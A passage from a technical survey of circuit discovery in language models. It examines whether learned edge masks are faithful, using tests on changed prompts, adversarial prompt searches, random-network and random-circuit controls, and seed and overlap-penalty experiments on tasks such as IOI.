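| Discovery set | f, addition | f, entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
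| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits worked on the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So it seems to combine two mechanisms, but this can't be seen from its faithfulness scores. The same pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine tested with the cruder EAP. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

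These circuits kept 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000, which left plenty of room for two mechanisms. A learned mask with 1,000 edges might have to leave one of them out.

Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts with similar attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. For all seven double failures, most prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits also clearly divided the variants between them, while circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently more informative than random grouping.

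### Learned masks on changed prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning masks for CodeLlama-13B on a changed prompt format. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One format gave the model an instruction, and the other, called few-shot, gave it three solved examples. They trained a mask on each format and tested each mask on both formats.

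| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement with model, instruction | Agreement with model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction mask | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot mask | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both masks | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

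The few-shot mask's accuracy fell from 87.25% to 75.75% under instruction prompting, but the intact model's accuracy also fell, by 7.25 points, so the mask's gap to the model grew from 2 points to 6.25. The instruction mask was itself 2.75 points below the model on instruction prompts, only 3.5 points better than the few-shot mask. The instruction mask transferred less well to few-shot prompts, where its gap to the model grew from 2.75 points to 14.75.

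Agreement with the model's answers is more informative than accuracy, because a circuit can keep its accuracy while making different mistakes. The few-shot mask disagreed with the model on 8.75% of few-shot prompts and 15.5% of instruction prompts. The instruction mask disagreed on 10% of instruction prompts and 21% of few-shot prompts. Changing the format roughly doubled the disagreement for both masks.

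Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 edges is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism accounts for much of the performance in both formats. The edges that the masks don't share are harder to interpret, since even masks trained on the same prompts differ when they start from different random values. Training several masks per format would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

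Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) provide the other evidence on learned masks in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then used continuous sparsification to train a mask over the model's neurons for each operation. Each mask entry is sigmoid(β · s), where s is learned. Raising β during training steepens the sigmoid and pushes the entries toward 0 or 1, without the random draws of a hard-concrete gate. An L1 penalty keeps the mask small. They replaced each removed neuron's activation with its average over the prompts for that operation.

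On its own task, the copy mask had a faithfulness of 0.94, measured as 1 minus a normalised distance between the output distributions. On swap prompts it scored 0.64 over all output symbols. But copying and swapping give different outputs only at the ends of the string, and there the copy mask scored only 0.01. It produced the whole swapped string correctly 16% of the time. Including the positions where both tasks have the same output in the average would have made the mask look much more general than it was. The same can happen with any changed prompt on which the old and new rules usually give the same output.

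A low score can be a good sign in this experiment, because Mondorf and colleagues changed the task itself and a circuit for copying shouldn't perform swaps. But the ablation may also contribute to the result. When they ran the copy mask on swap prompts, they still set the removed neurons to their average values on copy prompts, and those averages may have carried the information that the task was copying.

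### Different edges, one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives reasons not to infer a new mechanism from a new set of edges. It uses ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The sequences have the same format in all five conditions, but the words differ. Four conditions each use words from a different frequency band in the models' training data, and the fifth samples words in proportion to their frequency.

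Circuits from different bands had noticeably different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. Yet edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. The paper concludes that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and that small differences in the prompts can change which one it finds.

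The transfer test could reliably detect a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. To check that the method could detect real differences, the study also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations before the circuit search confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the method found different edges for the two rules and poor transfer between them.

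The result also depends on keeping only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### The same heads with different signals

This study changed only which words appeared. Reordering a sentence changes the positions from which the model has to retrieve information, and two studies suggest that models compute differently after such changes.

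*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt from one ordinary run of the model, without ablation. For each attention head, the method looks for the signals that make the head attend to a particular word. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along a specific direction. On IOI, the circuits clustered by prompt format, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. GPT-2 small's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes in wording. Across translations of IOI into several languages, the models reused many components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

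An edge mask would miss some of these differences, because it has only one entry per edge and two formats can use the same edge for different signals. A mask trained on ABBA sentences can also drop an edge that matters only for the signals in BABA sentences. The toy model assumed a single mechanism for both orders, but these results make that assumption less safe for GPT-2 small.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) varied the length of each number in an addition problem from one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked Gemma-2-2B's edges by how much ablating each one affected the answer. Grouping combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two lengths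 sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points. But the number of families depends on the cutoff, with only one family at 0.4 and a separate family for each combination near 1. The rankings show that edge importance changes gradually with the problem, but they don't show where the boundaries between mechanisms are.

### When the ablation supplies the answer

A circuit can also succeed on changed prompts because of the ablation. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds a sentence to IOI prompts so that both names occur twice. For example, it inserts "Mary was happy" between the clause about John and Mary going to the store and the one in which John gives someone a drink. Wang and colleagues' hand-found circuit detects the repeated name and suppresses it, so it should have trouble with these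 prompts. A third version mentions Mary three times. The table gives logit differences on each kind of prompt, and faithfulness here is the circuit's value divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Intact model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | After adding edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

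The circuit outperformed the model on both new versions. Its description specifies which word each head works on, and the heads that detect repetition receive unablated input only from the second "John". Mean ablation replaces their input from the second "Mary", so the circuit does not detect that Mary is repeated too, suppresses John and gets the right answer. In the intact model, the same heads respond to both names. One head that helps suppress a name attends about equally to the second John and the second Mary in the model, but more than twice as much to John in the circuit.

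Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found that the model uses all 26 of the original heads, with 10 additional edges when Mary occurs twice and 20 when she occurs three times. The extra edges carry the information about Mary that the original circuit lacked. Adding them lowers the logit difference and makes the circuit more faithful.

If the test had measured only accuracy, the original circuit would have seemed to generalise perfectly. Comparing the circuit with the intact model revealed the mismatch, and comparing attention inside the two explained it. Edge Pruning masks treat all words in the prompt alike, so they can't cut off one name's second mention in this way, though a mask with separate entries for each position could.

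### Searching for the worst prompts

Changed prompts test only the features that a researcher thinks of. A researcher can also score a circuit on a very large number of prompts and look at the worst results. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three hand-found circuits this way. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts that supplied the ablation signals, and computed the KL divergence for all one million pairs.

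| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Seven of the ten worst documentation pairs used the same replacement prompt, a piece of code with a parameter called "file". In these pairs, the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. The year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

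Even the average divergences are high. If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of only 0.6%. One likely cause is that the replacement prompts could differ in place and object as well as names. The IOI circuit is meant only to choose between names, so the ablated edges bring in other information from the replacement prompt, which raises the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The most useful result is therefore the set of features that recur among the worst pairs, because researchers can then test those features separately.

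The number of prompts limits what such a search can rule out. The largest of n independent divergences exceeds the true 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts requires about 30,000 prompts. The million pairs provide less assurance than a million independent pairs would, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements.

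The same procedure works for a learned mask and needs no retraining. If the prompts where the mask scores worst have nothing in common, the mask may be unreliable in general. If they share a feature, either the mask misses what the model does with that feature, or it correctly describes a mechanism that the model doesn't use on those prompts.

### Overfitted mask or second mechanism?

Suppose a mask trained on ABBA prompts is faithful on new ABBA prompts but not on BABA prompts. Suppose also that the intact model handles both types, and that a mask trained on BABA prompts is faithful on BABA prompts. The ABBA mask may rely on a shortcut, or it may correctly isolate a mechanism that the model uses only for ABBA prompts. Four further measurements can help distinguish these explanations.

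| Measurement | If the mask overfitted | If the model has two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Train more ABBA masks and score them on BABA | Some may work | All fail |
| Remove the ABBA mask's distinctive edges from the intact model | Little effect on either order | ABBA answers change more than BABA answers |
| Move an internal signal from an ABBA run into a BABA run | The signal has the same effect in both | The signal has a different effect or none |
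| Train one mask on both orders | It can be about as small as a separate mask | It needs to be larger |

Training more masks on ABBA prompts helps most when the original mask fitted accidents of its sample, and helps little when every ABBA sample permits the same shortcut, as in the toy model. Masks that all rely on that shortcut could all fail on BABA, so consistent failure there wouldn't show that the model has a second mechanism.

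Removing edges from the intact model is more informative here, because it tests whether the model uses them. In the toy model, removing the first-name route changes nothing, because the cancelling component then has nothing from that route to subtract. If the model had a real ABBA mechanism, removing it should damage ABBA answers and leave BABA answers mostly intact. Removing edges found only by the BABA mask should do the reverse. A backup component can hide either effect, so a null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the edges, unless the researcher also checks for components that become active after the removal.

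Moving a signal from one prompt format to the other tests whether both represent the same intermediate result in the same way. In an IOI model, a researcher could take the signal that marks John as the repeated name in an ABBA sentence and insert it into a BABA sentence where Mary is repeated. If both orders share this step, the model should now suppress John. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used such swaps between frequency bands and found that the internal representations were interchangeable. The researcher needs a good guess about which signal carries the information, and a failed swap may only mean that the guess was wrong.

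A mask trained on both orders needs the most careful interpretation, because a single circuit can be faithful to two kinds of prompt while combining separate mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits show. The researcher therefore has to compare sizes at equal faithfulness and check whether the same edges matter for both orders. Mechanisms can also share most of their parts. In Nainani and colleagues' experiment, the model used the same heads with a few extra edges. In that case, reporting which edges each format requires is more useful than asking whether there are one or two mechanisms.

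### Why success leaves imitation possible

Success on changed prompts rules out any shortcut that would give different answers on those prompts. It doesn't show that the circuit follows the model's own procedure, because the score still depends only on outputs. For example, the toy model's backup route would pass.

Mondorf and colleagues' trained masks show that a circuit can gain an ability nobody selected it for. They combined the mask for repeating a string with the mask for reversing one, keeping every neuron that was in either. On a third task, repeating only the last symbol, the two masks had accuracies of 6% and 0%, while their union reached 78%. They suggest that adding the second mask's neurons may shift the activations toward a state in which the model can do the third task. Nobody trained the union on that task, so its accuracy doesn't come from fitting, but we also can't infer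 from it whether the intact model performs the task in the same way.

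## Control experiments: random networks, random circuits and deliberately different masks

A control experiment runs the same mask training where it ought to fail, to estimate how often it finds an equally good circuit when the proposed mechanism doesn't exist. Tests on new prompts can't measure this. If the training also succeeds in a network that never learned the task, or finds a second circuit that shares almost no edges with the first, a high score is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

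Suppose a search finds a circuit with at least 95% accuracy in 95 of every 100 models that use the proposed mechanism, and in 80 of every 100 that don't. If both kinds of model are equally common, finding such a circuit raises the probability that a model uses the mechanism from 50% to only 54%. If the search succeeded in just 5 of every 100 models without the mechanism, finding one would raise the probability to 95%.

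### Masks on untrained networks

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues froze networks with random weights and trained only a binary mask over those weights, so the networks' ability came from the choice of which weights to keep. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) reports that Zhou and colleagues' best results were on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that performance fell on harder tasks.

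Cao and colleagues used this as a control for their BERT masks. They trained the same kind of mask on the pre-trained model, on a copy that kept the original word embeddings but had random weights in every layer, and on a copy whose embeddings were random too. The table shows accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and the standard metric for each of the other two tasks.

| Task | Pre-trained | Random layers | Everything random |
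|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Sentence parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The tagging mask scored 87.5% on layers that had learned nothing, so a high score alone doesn't show that the layers learned anything about the task. A word's identity often determines its part of speech, and the embeddings still carried that identity. Pre-training the layers added only 6 points on tagging, compared with 33 on parsing, so the parsing mask is much better evidence that BERT's layers had learned something relevant.

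Cao and colleagues conclude that a mask is less able than a small trained classifier to learn a task by itself. On the fully random model, the mask scored lower than the classifier on parsing (39.8 against 42.8) and on names (30.8 against 53.3), but slightly higher on tagging (71.5 against 69.2). The mask and the classifier each also had a trained output layer, which accounts for some of their performance on random weights.

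The weights that the masks kept were concentrated in particular layers of the pre-trained model (lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for names), but were spread evenly in the model with random layers. A researcher could make the same comparison for circuits, since a mask that merely assembles a solution from whatever is available is less likely to favour particular layers.

Csordás and colleagues masked individual weights in trained networks. To test whether the masked network still performed the original operation, they applied the finished mask to roughly half the network and left the other half intact. If the mask had created a new procedure, the masked early layers would probably produce outputs that the unmasked later layers couldn't use.

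Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The networks included a transformer that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, an image classifier and several networks for arithmetic. The exception was a large network trained to do two separate additions, which lost much more accuracy when only its early layers were masked. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it combined several alternative pathways and that the mask cut some of them in half. A smaller version did not have this problem.

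They offer several reasons why their masks behaved better than masks on random weights. Training tunes a network's existing parts to the task, which probably leaves fewer radically different solutions for a mask to find. They also trained each mask on a subset of the network's own training data, so the easiest way for a mask to score well was to select the part that already did the task.

### Weights offer more freedom than edges

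These experiments masked weights or neurons, so they apply only partly to circuits made of edges. For the BERT matrices that Cao and colleagues masked, a mask over single weights has 42.5 million entries, while their usual mask over neurons has 55,296. An edge mask for GPT-2 small has 32,491 entries.

A weight mask can also change what a component computes. For example, a neuron that adds 0.5 times one input to −0.5 times another responds to the difference between them, but if the mask removes the second weight, the neuron responds to the first input alone. A neuron with 768 incoming weights can be masked in 2^768 ways, and some of the resulting neurons will be useful even if the weights are random. An edge mask leaves every component's weights in place and only determines which earlier outputs reach each component.

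This makes it harder, but not impossible, for an edge mask to build a procedure from nothing. A component can behave very differently when most of its inputs are missing, as one of the IOI circuits below shows.

Bhaskar and colleagues report no random-network control for Edge Pruning. Such a control would need care because Edge Pruning trains a circuit to match the intact model. An untrained model gives nearly the same output for a prompt and its twin, so even an empty circuit would match it closely. The control would instead have to train the circuit towards the correct answers, and use the same loss on the trained model. The case study of weight-sparse models describes another control, which keeps the trained model but replaces the task with a nonsensical one.

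### Random circuits of the same size

A control that takes less compute keeps the same model and replaces the circuit with a random one of equal size. *MechRL* includes this among its validity checks, to test whether it matters which edges a circuit contains or only how many. It measures faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the empty circuit's, so a score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. On seven tasks that its search agent had not trained on, the agent's circuits kept between 480 and 1,175 edges and had a faithfulness of 0.83 or more. Random circuits of the same sizes scored 0.00 on all seven.

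Beating a random circuit is easy. In MIB's random baseline, even half of GPT-2 small's edges recover almost none of the IOI behaviour. A random circuit with 628 of about 32,000 edges has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of containing any given three-edge path. Nearly every method that returns connected paths would beat it, including one that returns a shortcut.

Random circuits are harder to beat if their edges come from a better pool. *MechRL* first ranks edges with EAP-IG and lets its agent choose only from the top 3,000. A random circuit of 628 edges from that pool has about a 1 in 110 chance of containing a given three-edge path. The paper notes that any sufficiently large subset of the pool reaches the faithfulness target. It doesn't specify which pool the random circuits came from or how many it drew, although both affect what a score of 0.00 means.

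The number of random circuits sampled limits the strength of any statistical claim. If b of n random circuits score at least as high as the proposed one, a standard estimate of the probability that a random circuit does so is (b + 1)/(n + 1). The lowest possible estimate is 0.5 with one random circuit, 0.05 with 19 and 0.001 with 999.

*MechRL* also makes a more informative comparison, between the agent's circuit and the same number of edges taken from the top of the ranking the agent received. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful as the top-ranked edges on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to be in the top-ranked set. Deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks, so the agent did more than copy the ranking.

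But even a well-chosen random circuit controls only for size. A learned mask is selected from a huge number of candidates, while a random circuit isn't selected at all, so beating it shows only that optimisation did better than chance, which is expected. To control for the search as well, the comparison has to be with a mask trained with equal effort on a random network, on a nonsensical task, or on the same model but with an objective that makes it differ from the original mask.

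### The same search from different starting points

The simplest way to look for a different circuit is to change the random seed. The Edge Pruning study with 12 seeds found nearly equal scores at target sparsities of 97.5% for IOI, 99% for the later-year task and 97% for pronouns. The 12 seeds gave 66 pairs of circuits per task, with a typical Jaccard index of 0.5 to 0.7.

Two random circuits of these sizes would have an index of 0.005 to 0.015. The runs therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but a researcher who trains only one mask can't tell which edges another seed would have replaced. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant.

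*All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeats this experiment with two losses. One is Edge Pruning's usual KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, and the other is a cross-entropy loss that depends only on how much probability the circuit gives to the answer. Both versions replace removed edges with signals from a twin prompt.

| Task and loss | Mean edges | Edges in every run | Lowest Jaccard index | Mean accuracy |
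|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 0.34 | 97.0% |
| IOI, cross-entropy | 320 | 35 | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation, KL divergence | 3,428 | 1,570 | 0.34 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation, cross-entropy | 1,749 | 329 | 0.11 | 99.8% |

With KL divergence, nearly half of an average circuit appeared in every run. With cross-entropy, the share was 11% for IOI and 19% for documentation. The paper concludes that Edge Pruning's apparent stability comes from matching the full distribution, which forces it to keep edges that have little to do with the task.

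Another, less sceptical reading of the result is that fewer circuits can satisfy KL divergence because it constrains about 50,000 probabilities per prompt, while cross-entropy constrains one. The extra constraints are useful if the aim is to explain the model's output, even when they concern words other than the two names. Choosing circuits by accuracy would have favoured the less reproducible ones, since they scored higher on both tasks.

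Other search methods also depend on arbitrary choices. ACDC visits heads of the same layer in an order that the model doesn't determine, and changing that order while keeping the threshold fixed produced different IOI circuits. EAP has no random step, but changing the names in the prompts changed its circuits, and larger circuits overlapped less.

### Penalising overlap with an earlier circuit

Seeds only reveal the alternatives that a search happens to reach. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* therefore looks for alternatives deliberately, by adding a penalty to DiscoGP's edge masks. Let R be the set of edges in circuits already found, and let l_e be the trained number for edge e. The new term is

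L_overlap = (1/N) · Σ_(e in R) sigmoid(l_e),

where N is the number of edges in the model. In DiscoGP, sigmoid(l_e) is the probability of keeping edge e, so the sum is the expected number of reused edges. The ordinary sparsity penalty charges λ_s/N for each edge the mask expects to keep, and the overlap penalty adds λ_o/N if the edge is in R. The optimiser can still reuse an edge, but only if that edge lowers the rest of the loss enough to justify the extra charge.

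On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the overlap is about twice what chance predicts, although the paper calls it close to chance. The optimiser kept this many shared edges despite an extra penalty on each one.

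The circuits look more alike when compared by component. Circuit A uses 67.7% of the model's components and B uses 73.0%, even though each has under 4% of the edges. Their components overlap by 64.2%, but random selections of the same sizes would overlap by 54%, so most of this agreement is uninformative.

The same procedure found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11% on eight other datasets. Seven of these test grammar, for example whether "herself" or "himself" should follow "Margaret is describing", and the eighth uses Python documentation. Both circuits in each pair were more than 91% accurate. Without the penalty, circuits from two seeds overlapped by about 19% to 26%, so the penalty reduced overlap substantially.

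These accuracies may not come from held-out prompts, because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes no separate test set. It also keeps only IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, so the experiment doesn't test whether the circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far a circuit favors the right name over the wrong one, or how much probability it gives to anything else. The experiment shows that very different masks can produce the same answers on these prompts, which is a weaker result than showing that they match the model on new prompts.

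### Twenty circuits with a common core

Across 20 penalised runs of the search on IOI, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all 20. The paper takes this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

The ratio of edges common to all circuits to edges found in any circuit cannot rise as runs accumulate, because another circuit can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second. But the real circuits overlap more than chance would predict, because the optimiser repeatedly selected some of the same edges despite the penalty. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did.

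The common edges also matter. The 11-edge intersection still chose the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. An exhaustive search within it found a circuit of just three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

1. From the input to the first MLP.
2. From the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, the eighth head in the eleventh layer (numbering starts at 0).
3. From head 10.7 to the output.

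Removing these three edges from the penalised IOI circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When the search couldn't use the three edges, it found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Circuits that share under 1% of their edges can therefore depend on the same short path. The Jaccard index doesn't reflect this because it weights every edge equally, including those that, according to the paper, may be noise.

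### What the three-edge circuit computes

The wiring suggests how three edges can do so well. Head 10.7 receives nothing through its query and key inputs, which normally determine where it attends. With zeros there, every word gets the same attention score, so the head attends equally to all the words up to the current one. Its value input comes from an MLP that processes each word separately. The circuit can therefore only average information about individual words and cannot determine who did what.

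A uniform average is enough for IOI because the wrong name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In "After Mary and John reached the store, John handed a drink to", a uniform average over the 13 tokens gives John a weight of 2/13 and Mary 1/13. If the head lowers each name's score in proportion to its weight, John's score falls more than Mary's, which favors the correct answer, Mary.

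In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to Mary and lowers her score, which works against the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right name by making the head do something it doesn't do in an ordinary run. That would be task imitation in a circuit with three edges, far too few to memorise the prompts.

The changed prompts used by Nainani and colleagues could test this explanation. If it is correct, the circuit should score the two names about equally when both occur twice, and should score John higher when Mary occurs three times and John twice. GPT-2 small scores Mary higher in both cases. New IOI prompts of the usual form wouldn't reveal this difference, because the wrong name always occurs exactly once more than the right one.

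*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes instead that none of the three edges is necessary, based on IOI accuracy after removing them from the otherwise intact model.

| Removed from the intact model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge already breaks the three-edge path, since the edges form a single chain. Accuracy barely changed, so the model can choose the right name without that path. It is harder to explain why removing a second edge, one of head 10.7's value edges, would lower accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Once the head's edge to the output is gone, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP in its own layer and the components of the final layer. The lower accuracy is also well below chance, so the damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on most prompts and hasn't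 simply lost the ability to tell the names apart.

The paper next searched for circuits on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, with all three edges forbidden. It found sparse, accurate circuits for each order and concluded that the core seems necessary only when the task includes both orders.

A shortcut could produce the same result, because a circuit can pick the right name by its position when every prompt has the same order, as the first-name route does in the toy model. Mixing the orders rules out this shortcut, and the search then failed to reach 80% without the core. Scoring each single-order circuit on the other order would help show whether it does IOI in another way or only follows a rule about position.

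### A counting argument for many circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect such alternatives. Suppose each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output on each prompt, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some must have nearly the same effect.

To make this precise, let s be the number of edges in a circuit, E the number available, B the largest contribution of any edge and δ the difference we are willing to ignore. If we record D output numbers in total, every sum lies between −sB and sB on each of them. Dividing that range into steps of size δ gives at most

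K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

distinguishable results. If the number of circuits, C(E, s), exceeds K, at least two circuits must give the same result to within δ. With even more circuits per result, some pair must also have few edges in common.

This result depends on the number of prompts in the same way as the earlier calculation of how many masks could fit a discovery set. The proof treats each component's whole output as one edge, which gives E = 12 × 13 = 156 for GPT-2 small. There are fewer than 2^156 circuits of any one size, while K is at least 2^D, so the guarantee no longer holds once we record 156 numbers, such as one logit difference on each of 156 prompts.

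With the 32,491 edges used in the experiments, the guarantee extends to somewhat larger test sets. If no edge contributes more than δ, at least two circuits of 1,158 edges must collide on test sets of up to about 640 prompts. On larger test sets, two such circuits may still collide, but the counting argument no longer proves that they must.

A collision also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. To show that they agree with the model, the theorem assumes that removing the other edges changes each logit by less than half the model's margin. For example, if the model prefers its first choice by 3 logits, changing each logit by less than 1.5 can't alter that choice. The theorem also relies on a linear sum, which may be a poor approximation when a circuit removes 96% of the edges.

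### Redundant mechanisms or constructed circuits?

The low overlaps have two main explanations. GPT-2 small may contain several mechanisms for IOI, and each search may isolate a different one. Or the search may combine parts of the model into circuits that work only when the rest is switched off.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* favours the first explanation and concludes that each circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task. It argues that the circuits are not backup mechanisms, because backup heads stay mostly inactive until the usual heads are removed, whereas these circuits are active in ordinary runs.

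Networks can learn the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and found that the networks used mostly different weights for each pair. When they removed every weight that the mask for the first pair had kept, a recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on that pair but stayed at 100% on the second.

The two IOI circuits fail the equivalent test. Removing circuit A from the model leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B were an independent mechanism that worked in the intact model, it should still produce the right name. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or it fails when other parts of the model are active, or removing A damages the signals that B receives.

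DiscoGP's training makes this result likely, because its loss rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. Two fully independent mechanisms could not both meet that requirement, since each would keep the task working without the other. Removing 1,158 randomly chosen edges from the intact model would be a useful control. If accuracy also fell to about 46%, the collapse would reflect general damage and would provide little evidence about either circuit.

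Zero ablation makes constructed circuits easier to find. In the three-edge circuit, head 10.7 averages over the whole sentence only because its query and key inputs are zero. If the removed edges carried signals from a twin prompt instead, those inputs would have realistic values and the head would attend to particular words again. Supporters of zero ablation reply that twin signals leave too much information in the removed edges to show that a circuit can do the task alone. That objection is fair if a circuit has to be self-sufficient, but a circuit running alone may be in a state that the intact model never enters.

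The ACDC runs used both ablations at the same threshold. With twin signals, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of these (49%) appeared in every run. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 (14%) appeared in every run, although the larger circuits could also contain more unnecessary edges.

Zero ablation can't fully explain the low overlap between circuits, because the Edge Pruning circuits trained with cross-entropy overlapped by as little as 6% even though their ablated edges carried activations from a paired prompt instead of zeros. A loss computed only on the answer seems to allow many different circuits under either kind of ablation.

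The usual criteria for a good circuit also don't guarantee a unique answer. In a post written for a research training programme, Niels and Iván describe a model in which one component, A, performs the task alone. Two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel in the final sum. Under zero ablation, keeping only one of these two makes the answer wrong.

Component A alone and the circuit with all three components are both faithful, complete and minimal by the definitions Wang and colleagues used for IOI. The larger circuit counts as minimal because removing either constant by itself ruins performance, and the definition doesn't require testing the removal of both together. If the replacement signals came from other prompts, each constant would keep its usual value after removal, and neither would seem necessary.

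In this example, checking groups of components would identify the unnecessary pair. It wouldn't help researchers choose between circuits A and B for IOI, which overlap only slightly and neither of which contains the other. The most useful evidence there would come from the intact model. Researchers could compare each head's attention inside the circuit with its attention in an ordinary run of the model, then replace the signals on the circuit's distinctive edges with signals from a twin prompt and measure how the model's answer changes. A circuit that depends on head 10.7 averaging the whole sentence should fail the attention comparison.

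## Tests against circuits that are already known

Nobody knows the true circuit for any task in GPT-2 small, so control experiments there can only show how easy it is to get a good score. To check whether a mask is correct, researchers build small transformers whose mechanism they know in advance, search them for a circuit, and compare the edges they find with the true ones.

### Programs compiled into weights

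*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's components. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

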